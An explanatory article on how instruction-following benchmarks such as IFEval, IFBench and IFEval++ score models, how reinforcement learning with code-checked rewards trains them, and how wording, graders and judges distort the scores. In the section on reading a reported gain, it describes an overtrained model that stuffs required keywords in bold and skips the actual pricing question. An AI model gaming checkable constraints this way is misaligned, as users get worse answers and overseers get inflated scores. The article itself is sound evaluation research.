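# How prompt wording, grader choice and judge bias change measured instruction-following

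## What an instruction-following score measures

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a user explicitly asks in a prompt. Such a prompt usually contains a request, which is the task itself (such as writing a blog post or a summary), and constraints, which are conditions the answer must meet, such as a minimum length or a word to leave out. An instruction-following score measures adherence, which is the share of constraints, or of whole prompts, that a grader counts as satisfied over a fixed set of test prompts.

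Developers use instruction-following scores to compare models and to show that a round of training has worked. The score depends on the model, the wording of the test prompts and the grader. A higher score after training may therefore come from better behaviour, a quirk of the test, or both.

The grader can be a person, a second language model (a judge), or a short program that checks one kind of constraint (a code checker). In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) chose code checkers, arguing that human graders are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and that a judge's quality depends on the underlying model. A program can't determine whether an answer has a funny tone, so their benchmark, IFEval, is limited to constraints that code can check, such as word counts, required and forbidden keywords, capital letters, JSON format and a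 fixed closing phrase. It has 25 types of constraint and 541 prompts.

### One prompt, from template to percentage

Each constraint type starts as a template with blanks. The length template asks for an answer of at least, around or at most N words. Filling in "at least" and 400 and attaching the result to a request produces a prompt like the example in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which asks for a blog post on how to sleep well, "with at least 400 words". The dataset stores the checker's settings with the prompt, in this case a relation ("at least") and a number of words (400).

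Suppose the model receives the prompt and writes 430 words. The checker receives the answer and the two settings, counts the words, compares 430 with 400 and returns True. It doesn't use the request, so it would also return True for 430 words about tyre pressure, and it would return False for an excellent post of 390 words. IFEval therefore doesn't measure response quality, which is how well the answer serves the request.

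Zhou and colleagues started with base prompts carrying one to three randomly chosen constraints. Pasting templates onto requests produces contradictions, such as five paragraphs in under twenty words, so they used a language model to find and remove the illogical prompts. Pasting also fixes the phrasing, so a good score might show only skill with one form of words. To vary the phrasing, they used a model again to rephrase the remaining prompts, then checked and edited every prompt by hand. The wording therefore varies across the benchmark, but each prompt appears in only one wording. Passing the sleep prompt doesn't show whether a model would pass a paraphrase of it, or a version that says "around 450 words".

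Many prompts carry more than one constraint, so the score depends on whether one counts individual constraints or whole prompts. Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a page from the UK AI Security Institute's library of evaluations, gives an example prompt that asks for a summary of a Wikipedia article in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. An answer that meets the length and highlighting constraints but contains one comma scores two out of three on instruction-level accuracy, the share of individual constraints met, and zero on prompt-level accuracy, the share of prompts with every constraint met.

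Code also checks text literally. If a prompt asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type break the exact match, and the checker returns False even though any reader would say the answer complied. Strict accuracy counts this as a failure. Loose accuracy also checks copies of the answer with the asterisks, the first line (to drop an opening such as "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, or any combination of these removed. That makes eight versions including the original, and the constraint passes if any one of them passes.

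This leniency can also introduce errors. Zhou and colleagues point out that cutting the first line can make an answer that breaks a word limit pass, so they offer loose accuracy only as a complement to the strict score. For example, if the limit is "at most 400 words", a 410-word answer with a fifteen-word opening line fails the strict check but passes the loose one. The edits only remove text, so they can't make an answer that fails "at least 400 words" pass, and the sleep prompt gets the same verdict under both scores.

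A prompt can count as a loose pass even when no single version of the answer meets all its constraints, because the formula tests each constraint separately over the eight versions. For example, a prompt might ask for at least 400 words and no commas, and get a 403-word answer whose only comma is in the opening line, "Sure, here it is:". The full answer meets the length requirement, and the version without the first line meets the comma rule but has only 399 words. Each constraint is met by at least one version, so the prompt passes.

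Combining two units of scoring with two levels of strictness gives four scores. Zhou and colleagues published all four for the two models they tested in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's small PaLM 2 S. The last row and the last column are simple arithmetic on their figures.

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level strict | 76.89 | 43.07 | 33.82 |
| Prompt-level loose | 79.30 | 46.95 | 32.35 |
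| Instruction-level strict | 83.57 | 55.76 | 27.81 |
| Instruction-level loose | 85.37 | 59.11 | 26.26 |
| Mean of the four | 81.28 | 51.22 | 30.06 |

All the scores in a model's column come from the same set of outputs. Changing only the scoring formula changes PaLM 2 S's score by 16 points and the gap between the two models by more than seven.

There is no agreement on which of these to report as "the IFEval score". Inspect Evals averages all four. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), a paper on selecting training examples, does the same and describes the average as the standard protocol. The documentation of EvalScope, another evaluation toolkit, lists prompt-level strict accuracy as the primary metric. The two conventions give GPT-4 scores that differ by more than four points, so comparing a model's scores before and after training means little unless both come from the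 same formula.

### New constraints on real requests

IFEval has become easy. Dong and colleagues measured 95.9% for GPT-5, and Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, note scores above 80% for models with as few as two billion parameters. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 constraint types without learning to follow constraints in general, so they built IFBench, which has 58 new constraint types and 300 prompts.

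The requests come from WildChat, a collection of logged ChatGPT conversations. They were taken from conversations that WildChat's creators had not released, so that no model could have trained on them. Human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. The constraints cover counting, ratios, formatting, copying parts of the input, and operations on words and sentences. For example, a response may have to contain two declarative sentences for every question. As in IFEval, a Python function checks whether the response meets the constraint, with a strict and a loose version. In the ordinary setting, the model receives the request and constraint together. There is also a multi-turn setting, in which the model is first shown an answer to the request and must then rewrite it to satisfy the constraint.

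When the benchmark appeared, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the drop from IFEval to overfitting, meaning that models handle familiar constraint types well but not new ones. They may well be right, but the drop alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because they also chose constraints for difficulty, and a harder test lowers scores whether or not a model has overfitted. A better test would compare familiar and new constraints of equal difficulty.

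Scores have risen considerably since. Ai2, the institute behind IFBench, wrote in May 2026 that the benchmark had still not saturated, and reported scores of 82.9% for xAI's Grok 4.20, 75.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and between 54.3% and 58.6% for the leading Claude models. Five weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, removed IFBench from its composite index "due to saturation", but continued to run it on new releases. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless newer models had closed most of the 28-point spread in Ai2's scores by then. Grok 4.3 has the top score on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *IFBench Benchmark*, at 83.3%.

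Here too, the name covers more than one procedure. Artificial Analysis runs 294 questions five times each, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In its evaluation dashboard, Pipette, the model developer Liquid AI uses all 300 prompts, also with five samples each, and publishes the mean prompt-level loose accuracy.

### How a reward changes a model

IFEval and IFBench can grade a finished model. The same kind of checker can also train one. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, something scores them, and an update makes the better-scored attempts likelier. The method that Pyatkin and colleagues use is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, with some randomness so that they differ. A grader gives every answer a number *r*, its reward.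 The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer *i*:

*Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)*

The update raises the probability of every piece of text in an answer if the answer's advantage is positive, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A cap limits how far one update can usefully move these probabilities, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage is relative, so an answer gets credit only for being better than the other answers to the same prompt.

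Suppose the model writes 16 posts for the sleep prompt, the number Pyatkin and colleagues sample, and four of them reach 400 words. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each long post then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each short one about −0.58. Over many such updates, the model learns to write longer posts. But all four passing posts get the same advantage, whether the model reached 400 words by adding advice or by repeating itself. If all 16 posts pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt gives no useful signal. *RePO* (2025) proposes a fix for this limitation.

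Pyatkin and colleagues call their version IF-RLVR, for instruction following by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They take requests from a public dataset, append one or more constraints, and let code checkers supply the reward. The constraints come from IFEval's list and from 29 new training types that do not overlap with IFBench's 58. For a prompt with *n* constraints the reward is a weighted sum:

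*reward = Σ (verdictᵢ × multiplierᵢ × weightᵢ), for i = 1 to n*

Here *verdictᵢ* is the checker's result on constraint *i*, and the multiplier and weight set how much that constraint counts. If every multiplier and weight is one, an answer that meets two of three constraints earns 2. The reward therefore gives partial credit and is closer to instruction-level accuracy than to prompt-level accuracy. The formula has no term for response quality.

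People often use "reward shaping" broadly, to mean the choice of such reward terms. In an older, stricter sense, it means adding rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to bonuses that lacked a particular form, in which the bonus for moving from one state to the next equals the difference between the two states in some fixed function, called the potential. Ignoring any discount on later rewards, a learner that returns to its starting state gains no net bonus, so it cannot profit from going in loops. The paper proves that adding a reward of this form leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and that any other added reward may make a worse behaviour optimal unless further assumptions hold.

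Rewards for constraints aren't guaranteed to leave the best-scoring answer unchanged. A bonus for reaching 400 words, given for the finished post, changes which post scores best, as its designers intend. The same is true of the score that Pyatkin and colleagues add to the checkers' verdicts in one experiment, which comes from a preference model (a model that predicts which answers people like). These rewards are shaping only in the broad sense, and whether they improve the model has to be measured.

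### Four readings of a reported gain

Pyatkin and colleagues report that training of this sort raised the IFEval score of one model with eight billion parameters by roughly ten points. This gain is the trained model's score minus the starting model's, under the published prompts and grader. It doesn't by itself establish what changed in the model.

Some of the ten points may be a measurement artefact, produced by the prompts or the grader without a matching change in how well the answers meet their constraints. For example, if the starting model tended to put its postscripts in bold and the trained model has stopped, strict accuracy rises even though the user gets the same postscript.

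The change can also be a real but narrow improvement. The model may now reliably reach 400 words when a prompt asks for "at least 400 words" but do no better than before on close variants of that prompt, which Dong and colleagues call cousin prompts. Theirs include a paraphrase of the sleep prompt, a version that asks for around 450 words, and a version with an extra demand about paragraph breaks. A model may also improve only on the types of constraint it was trained on, such as length and keywords, and not on others, such as the ratio of statements to questions.

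Adherence can also rise while response quality falls. Pyatkin and colleagues give an extreme example from a model overtrained on constraints. The prompt asks by how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and adds that the answer must run to at least 972 words, include four given keywords, use the word "interview" at least five times and highlight at least six sections. The model repeats the required words in bold and does no arithmetic. Code can check all of the added constraints, but none of them concerns the pricing question. Quality also fell beyond such extreme cases, according to a judge that rated answers against the request alone and scored the model higher before the training than after it. Judges make mistakes, so this comparison is only as reliable as the judge, but it is consistent with the example.

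Finally, the gain may be a broad improvement, in which the model meets constraints more often, even with wordings it has not seen and constraint types it was not trained on, and its answers still serve the request as well as before. Most readers probably take a higher score to mean this. However, a single benchmark score supports this interpretation least, because the benchmark does not test prompts outside its own set and the checker does not measure how well the answers serve the request.

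One training run can produce all of these effects. Of the ten points gained, two might disappear under loose grading (the artefact), five more might disappear with reworded prompts and new constraint types (the narrow change), and three might survive both (the broad change). The blog posts might also get steadily worse to read. This loss of quality can accompany any real change in behaviour, but it isn't part of the ten points. Because the checkers don't grade how well an answer fulfils the request, detecting the loss takes a separate measurement of the same answers.

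## How far prompt wording moves the score, and how to sample it

*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) defines prompt sensitivity as a large change in a model's behaviour or performance when someone rewords an instruction without changing its meaning. IFEval tests each prompt in only one wording, so its score can hide this sensitivity.

Research on prompt sensitivity predates current models. Sclar and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of formatting choices that carry no meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy differed significantly between rewordings of the same tasks and argued for testing with several prompts. But *POSIX* (2024), which proposed an index of prompt sensitivity, reported that announcements of widely used models often included no analysis of it. For constraints that code can check, the main evidence comes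 from IFEval++, an extension of IFEval by Dong and colleagues (ACL 2026).

### A pilot with word counts

Dong and colleagues started with 48 IFEval prompts that set a word count. They had OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini turn each one into a template with blanks for the relation ("at least", "at most" or "around") and the number. They then filled the blanks with every combination of relation and multiple of ten from 50 to 800, and gave the resulting 10,944 prompts (48 templates × 3 relations × 76 numbers) to Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B.

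Neighbouring numbers often gave different results. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures. Extra difficulty can't explain those failures, since any post that satisfies "at most 600 words" also satisfies "at most 610". Prompts that used "around" gave the most trouble. The larger Qwen3-32B was unstable too.

It's less clear that the number itself explains them. Any edit to a prompt can lead the model to write a different post, even under greedy decoding, where it always picks the likeliest next piece of text. If a model stays under the limit in 80% of attempts, whatever the limit is, two neighbouring prompts will get different verdicts about 32% of the time by chance. With one answer per prompt, the pilot can't separate an effect of the number from this variation.

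### How IFEval++ varies a prompt

IFEval++ keeps IFEval's 541 prompts and adds nine cousin prompts to each, all written by a language model. Three are rephrasings, which keep the task, the constraints and the checker's settings. Three add a distractor, which is an extra constraint compatible with the original ones, but the checker grades only the original constraints. The last three change a number or relation and update the checker's settings to match. If a constraint has nothing to adjust, as with JSON output, the task changes instead.

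Only the rephrasings fit the usual definition of prompt sensitivity, because a distractor gives the model more to do and a changed constraint may be harder to meet. For example, a 600-word post satisfies "at least 400 words" but far exceeds "around 450".

A model that writes 4,869 new prompts will get some of them wrong, and a faulty prompt produces failures that look like the tested model's fault. Dong and colleagues therefore had GPT-5-mini screen the prompts, using the checkers' source code to compare each prompt's requirements with what the code tests. To measure its recall, they told the model writing the prompts to insert errors on purpose. GPT-5-mini caught 898 of 900 faulty prompts while they were still refining its instructions, and then 2,997 of 3,000 new ones. Recall was high, but planted errors are probably easier to spot than an accidental shift in meaning. Precision was lower,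 at 90.0% on IFEval's original prompts, though many of the prompts it flagged there had real flaws.

Dong and colleagues also corrected measurement artefacts in IFEval itself, listing cases that cover 49 of its 541 prompts. One prompt asked for the letter o "at least 6 times" while the checker's settings required fewer than six, so a model that obeyed the prompt failed. Another asked for "at least 5 sections" where the code required exactly five. The most common correction, on 29 prompts, made explicit that an answer in all capitals or all lowercase had to be in English, which the checker had always required. Because of these corrections, the IFEval scores in this study, including GPT-5's 95.9%, aren't strictly comparable with scores published elsewhere.

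### What the fall in reliable@10 measures

Dong and colleagues score models by reliable@k, the share of test cases in which the model passes all *k* versions of the prompt. With *k* = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. They tested 20 proprietary and 26 open models, the newest from September 2025, with greedy decoding and prompt-level strict grading. The table shows GPT-5 (which had the highest reliable@10), the lowest scorer in each group, and two open models discussed below. The last column gives the calculated chance of ten passes in a row if every prompt were an independent trial at the model's IFEval accuracy.

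| Model | IFEval accuracy (%) | reliable@10 (%) | Relative fall (%) | Ten independent passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 78.4 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 71.0 | 22.9 | 43.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.3 | 61.6 | 27.0 | 18.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6 | 27.9 | 54.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 22.2 | 61.8 | 0.4 |

Dong and colleagues report that performance drops by up to 61.8%. The largest drop is for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study. Readers can easily mistake this figure for a fall in average accuracy, but models with the same average accuracy can have very different reliable@10 scores. Suppose two models each pass 80% of all prompts. One passes all ten versions of 80% of the test cases and no version of the rest, so its reliable@10 is 80%. The other passes eight of the ten versions of every test case, so its reliable@10 is zero.

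Adding more versions can only lower reliable@k, because each one is another chance to fail. It falls more slowly than the last column of the table predicts because some test cases are harder than others. Let *pᵢ* be the model's chance of passing any one version of test case *i*, and treat the versions of a case as separate trials. The expected score is then

*reliable@k = average of pᵢᵏ over all test cases*

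This is never smaller than the average *pᵢ* raised to the power *k*, and the two are equal only if every test case is equally hard. A reliable@10 above the independent figure therefore suggests that failures cluster in particular test cases. GPT-5 fails at least one version in about 117 of the 541 cases. If it still averaged 95.9% over all ten versions, it would have about 222 failures, or nearly two for each affected case. The same number of failures spread at random would affect about 185 cases.

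Average accuracy may also have fallen, but the main results don't show by how much, because they give accuracy only on the original prompts. A breakdown by constraint type for six models gives accuracy figures that are consistent with averages over all ten versions of each prompt. This average can be much higher than the share of prompts that models pass in all ten versions. When the constraint is to write entirely in capitals, the six models average 79.7% accuracy but pass all ten versions only 38.7% of the time. For adding a title, the figures are 99.1% and 96.0%. Models differ most in their consistency on word counts, where GPT-5 drops from 96.0% to 88.0% and Qwen3-32B from 83.1% to 40.0%.

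The JSON results look suspicious. All six models pass between 88.8% and 95.3% of the JSON prompts, yet each passes all ten versions in only nine, ten or eleven of what appear to be 17 cases, and GPT-5 does no better than GPT-4.1. When models of such different strength score about the same, faulty prompts are a plausible cause. For example, a distractor that asks for plain paragraphs would conflict with an instruction to use JSON. Dong and colleagues reasonably argue that GPT-5's overall score shows that most of their test cases are valid, but some of the 21.6% of cases that GPT-5 doesn't complete could still be faulty.

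Some of the fall would occur even if the prompt stayed the same. Dong and colleagues ran each original prompt ten times on four models, with random sampling, and counted how often all ten answers passed.

| Model | IFEval accuracy (%) | Same prompt, ten passes (%) | Ten cousin prompts, all passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
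| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |

Repetition alone produces a drop more than half as large as the full fall from accuracy to reliable@10 for the three Qwen models, and just under a third as large for Llama. The comparison is rough because the repeated runs used random sampling and the cousin prompts did not. Still, the fall can't all be attributed to differences between prompts.

Among the 26 open models, Google's Gemma-3-27B ranks 17th on IFEval and 7th on reliable@10, which Dong and colleagues cite as evidence that reliability is a separate property from accuracy. But the models ranked second to eighth on reliable@10 are within 2.2 points of each other, or about 12 test cases, so a few different verdicts could have moved Gemma several places up or down. The relative drop in score is better evidence for their claim, because Gemma lost 27.0% while several models with higher IFEval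 accuracy lost more than 30%.

### Rewording alone

IFEval++ also reports each kind of cousin prompt separately. In this table, reliable@2 covers the original prompt and one cousin, and reliable@4 covers the original and all three cousins of that kind.

| Model | IFEval accuracy (%) | Rephrased, reliable@2 (%) | Rephrased, reliable@4 (%) | Distractor, reliable@4 (%) | Changed constraint or task, reliable@4 (%) |
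|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 93.3 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 89.6 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6 | 53.0 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 47.5 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 |

Rewording lowers these models' scores less than the other changes do. Requiring GPT-5 to pass three rephrasings as well as the original lowers its score by 5.5 points, compared with 9.4 points for distractors and 7.2 for changed constraints or tasks. The same requirement lowers Llama-3.3-70B's score by only 3.2 points. The weakest models lose far more, such as 16.6 points for Qwen3-0.6B.

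GPT-5's fall from 95.9% to 93.3% means that in 2.6% of test cases it passed the original and failed the rephrasing. It may have failed the original and passed the rephrasing just as often, but reliable@2 doesn't count those cases. The score can therefore fall even if the two wordings are equally easy on average, so these figures aren't losses in average accuracy.

A comparison of averages avoids this problem. *RAIN-Merging* (2026), a paper on combining models to improve instruction following, takes 200 IFEval prompts, uses GPT-4o to write three paraphrases of each, and divides accuracy on the 600 paraphrases by accuracy on the originals. A ratio of one would mean no average loss. The starting model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, degraded "notably". So rewording can lower average accuracy as well as change individual verdicts, at least for some models. The model may be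 familiar with IFEval's own phrasing. Faulty paraphrases would also lower accuracy, so it matters how they are screened.

### The text around the constraint

Many systems place a system message, with general instructions from the developer, before the user's prompt. Dong and colleagues reran IFEval++ with six system settings: the default, three descriptions of a person the model was serving, a message describing the model as an expert Python programmer, and one describing it as highly skilled at following instructions. The default usually gave the best results. The message about following instructions didn't help, and some of the personal descriptions cut reliable@10 by up to 8.2%. A description of a finance manager interested in inventory accounting clearly hurt Qwen3-8B but made little or no difference to Llama-3.3-70B. Besides adding text, the personal descriptions included a competing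 instruction to adjust answers to the person.

A chat template is the markup that marks where the system message ends, the user's turn begins and the model's answer should start. Dong and colleagues used each model's official template, but this isn't always possible before training. Pyatkin and colleagues trained some base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been tuned for conversation. These models had no chat template, so they had no score before training from which to calculate a gain. After training with a special template that encourages reasoning, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.8% on IFEval and 53.7% on IFBench.

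The template can also confuse comparisons between trained models. After training, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.9% on IFBench, eight points below the base version. Pyatkin and colleagues credit reasoning for the base version's better result. They may be right, but the two runs started from different models and used different templates, so the difference can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

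Layout is another variable. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) tests a method that requires identifying which words in a prompt state the constraints, so it uses IFEval prompts rewritten with separate sections for the task and the instructions. The rewriting could have made the test easier, so as a control the paper reports scores for an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the original and rewritten prompts. It also compares four templates that differ in design and in where the instructions go. Anyone who changes the headings or separators in a benchmark needs the same control, because otherwise a gain from the new layout looks like a gain from the new method.

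The order of the constraints can also affect the score. Zeng and colleagues (2025), whose work Dong and colleagues survey, found that models often do better when a prompt lists the harder constraints before the easier ones. If a benchmark appends constraints in a random or fixed order, some of its difficulty therefore comes from the order.

Differences are larger when the constraint arrives in a later turn, as in IFBench's multi-turn setting. Pyatkin and colleagues trained both versions of Qwen2.5-7B on single-turn prompts and tested them in the single-turn and multi-turn settings.

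| Model and constraints | Same turn as the request (%) | Later turn (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, IFBench constraints | 45.9 | 71.7 | +25.8 |
| Instruction-tuned, IFEval constraints | 89.1 | 85.2 | −3.9 |
| Base, IFBench constraints | 55.8 | 50.0 | −5.8 |
| Base, IFEval constraints | 79.9 | 57.4 | −22.5 |

Moving the constraint to a later turn can raise or lower the score by more than 20 points. But the later turn also gives the model a finished draft to edit, and adding two questions to an existing text is a different task from writing a text that contains them. The score differences therefore reflect both the placement and the change of task. To isolate placement, one could put the draft and the constraint in a single turn and compare that with the multi-turn version.

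The setting also affects the measured gap between training recipes. For the instruction-tuned model on IFBench constraints, training on single-turn prompts beats training on multi-turn prompts by 11.2 points when the constraint comes with the request, but by only 3.1 points when it comes later.

### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact of grading?

Much of the apparent sensitivity may come from rigid graders, as Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025). They tested seven models on six question-answering benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each, and graded the results in two ways. The conventional approach compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options on multiple-choice questions and, for most open-ended questions, uses a program to extract the answer and match it to the reference. In the other approach, Gemini 2.0 Flash read each answer and judged whether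 it meant the same as the correct one.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under the conventional method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (Hua and colleagues also report a range of 17 points for the judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and may be a typo for 1.7.) The conventional method had marked correct answers wrong when they came in an unexpected form, and how often this happened depended on the template.

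The judge also made rankings steadier. Among the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between the rankings from any two templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. On GPQA Diamond, another multiple-choice set, the correlation for the same four models rose less, from 0.15 to 0.50. The higher figure of 0.90 for GPQA Diamond comes from adding three proprietary models to the judge's ranking.

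Grading with code doesn't necessarily cause the problem. For MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the grading program simplifies expressions and recognises equivalent ones, and the ranking correlation was 0.96 with either grader.

The human check in the same paper complicates its conclusion. Annotators graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. They gave all twelve answers the same verdict for 73% of the questions, ranging from 52% on GPQA Diamond to 88% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Hua and colleagues regard this as minimal variation, but it's hard to agree when changing the template changed the verdict at least once for more than a quarter of the questions. Average accuracy can stay steady because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The same could be happening in IFEval++, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.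 Well-graded averages may be fairly stable even though individual results are not.

The rigid-grading argument applies only partly to constraints that code checks. A good grader for question answering ignores the form of the answer because it is incidental, but in IFEval the form is often what the user asked for. A 390-word post is too short for "at least 400 words" however the prompt is worded, and a more tolerant grader would be wrong to pass it.

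The grader could still create false sensitivity in two ways. First, a new wording may change how often the model opens with "Sure, here it is:" or puts its postscript in bold, which would move strict accuracy without a change in adherence. Dong and colleagues used strict grading throughout, so some of the failures they count may be of this kind. Grading the same answers with the loose score too would show how many, although the loose score also has errors. Second, a rewording can drift away from what the code tests. If the original prompt asks for sections separated by three asterisks and the rephrasing asks only for "clearly separated sections", a sensible answer may fail. Screening prompts against the checker's code addresses only the second problem.

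### Sampling wordings in practice

Evaluators have to run several wordings because there is no good way to choose a representative one in advance. Dong and colleagues tried to predict from the prompt alone whether Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would comply. The models' stated confidence predicted this barely better than guessing. A classifier using their internal activations did better, but not well enough to rely on.

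The number of wordings to sample depends on what is being measured. For average adherence, the original prompt and three rephrasings are a reasonable minimum. Because failures cluster by test case, a fifth wording usually adds less information than a new case, so adding cases is a better use of a limited budget. Ten to twelve wordings make sense for measuring spread or the worst case. Hua and colleagues found that twelve templates gave much the same results on ARC-Challenge as more than a hundred. Using only rephrasings, Dong and colleagues found that reliable@k kept falling until about *k* = 16, and that Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini performed similarly at small *k* but diverged as *k* grew.

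Rephrasings should be grouped separately from distractors and changed constraints, because only rephrasings test wording alone. They should also be kept out of the training data. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on other cousin prompts made from the same IFEval prompts, removing only exact matches with the test set, and its reliable@10 rose from 34.8% to above 45%. Some of that gain may be real reliability and some may be familiarity with the test cases, and we can't tell how much of each from the score. It is safer to write new test wordings from requests that aren't in the training data.

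Evaluators can check that a rephrasing preserves the meaning by asking whether every answer that satisfies the original would also satisfy the new version, and vice versa. A model can do the first pass if it is given the checker's code and settings, and evaluators can plant some errors to measure how many it misses. A person should then read a random sample, along with every prompt that all the tested models fail.

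The starting model and the trained model should receive the same wordings, system message and layout. It also helps to run one wording as many times as there are rephrasings, with the same sampling settings. If the results vary as much across repeated runs as across rephrasings, wording isn't the cause of the variation. The final comparison has to include variance from wording along with several other sources.

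The mean score over all wordings estimates adherence for a user who might phrase the request in any of these ways, so it is the right basis for a reported gain. The spread shows how much a score from a single wording could mislead. If the same templates apply to every prompt, as in Hua and colleagues' study, the spread is the standard deviation of the template scores. If each prompt has its own paraphrases, that doesn't work, because the third paraphrase of one prompt is unrelated to the third paraphrase of another. The useful figures are then the shares of test cases in which the model passes all, some or none of the wordings.

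Reliable@k measures the worst case across *k* wordings of a prompt, which matters to anyone who needs a model to comply however the user phrases the request. It has to be reported with *k*, and it exaggerates improvements. If failures were independent, a five-point rise in the pass rate, from 90% to 95%, would raise reliable@10 by 25 points, from 35% to 60%.

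## Choosing between a code checker and a language-model judge

Two graders can give different scores to the same answers to the same prompts. A code checker costs almost nothing to run and always returns the same verdict on the same answer. A language-model judge can also grade tone, content and conditional instructions, which code usually can't, but it's poor at counting, and its verdicts can change between runs.

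Either grader can make two kinds of error. Its false credit rate is the share of unmet constraints that it marks as met, and its false rejection rate is the share of met constraints that it marks as unmet. The main concern with a reported gain is whether these rates differ between the starting model's answers and the trained model's.

### Where code checkers go wrong

Some objective constraints are hard to check with code. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for ten titles of no more than eight words each. A program can easily count the words in a title, but it first has to find the titles in the answer. Other constraints mix objective and subjective judgement, such as putting every adjective that expresses a feeling in bold.

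Code checkers work best when their input is already structured. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of AI agents that handle spoken calls, compares a code checker with two language-model judges on 97 calls. Three of the checks, such as whether the agent opened an account before verifying the caller, need only a log of the software tools the agent used. Both judges agreed with the code on all 151 of these verdicts. The code made mistakes when it had to extract values from speech. It misread postal codes and confused the number of instalments with the length of a term.

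A code checker also applies only one reading of an instruction. Dong and colleagues corrected four IFEval prompts that asked for two responses but didn't say that the responses had to differ, although the code required it. They relaxed three more that required a response entirely in one language, such as Swahili, but also required English keywords. IFEval's letter counter handled only a to z, so it couldn't grade a prompt that asked for at least four "#" characters. Six prompts gave contradictory instructions, such as repeating a request that contains commas but using no commas in the response.

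Only some of these flaws distort a measured gain. No model can satisfy the six contradictory prompts, so they lower the maximum prompt-level score by 1.1 points both before and after training and don't affect the difference. A mismatch between the prompt and the code is more dangerous, as when the prompt asks for "at least 5 sections" and the code requires exactly five. If the starting model sometimes writes six sections and the trained model always writes five, the score rises even though both models followed the prompt.

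Audits suggest that simple checkers are usually right. For *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), a benchmark that puts up to 20 instructions in one prompt, people labelled between 15 and 31 answers per checker without seeing its verdicts. Eighteen of the 19 audited checkers agreed with every label. The other, which looks for at least two named sources, wrongly rejected three of 15 answers. The benchmark's developers also fixed a bug that made the title check mistake the opening line of a code block for a short title, and re-scored the stored outputs. These samples are small, and a checker with an 18% error rate would still get 15 out of 15 answers right about one time in twenty. The paper acknowledges that a fuller audit is still needed.

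Larger checkers fail more often. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks for coding agents, reports 28 defects in its own grading code. Twenty-four rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the developers had first blamed the model. The imbalance may partly arise because people investigate surprising failures but usually don't investigate passes. Running a known correct solution through the checker, as these developers did, reveals false rejections, but deliberately wrong answers are needed to reveal false acceptances.

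### Where judges go wrong

A judge is the practical choice for many constraints that depend on meaning. In one example from Wen and colleagues, a model must describe a painting in English if the painting contains an animal, and in Chinese otherwise. The judge has to determine whether the painting contains an animal before it checks the language.

Judges can also miss obvious things. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, judge errors included missing that the agent had disabled something and then enabled it again, overlooking a clause, and giving a verdict that contradicted the evidence the judge had just quoted.

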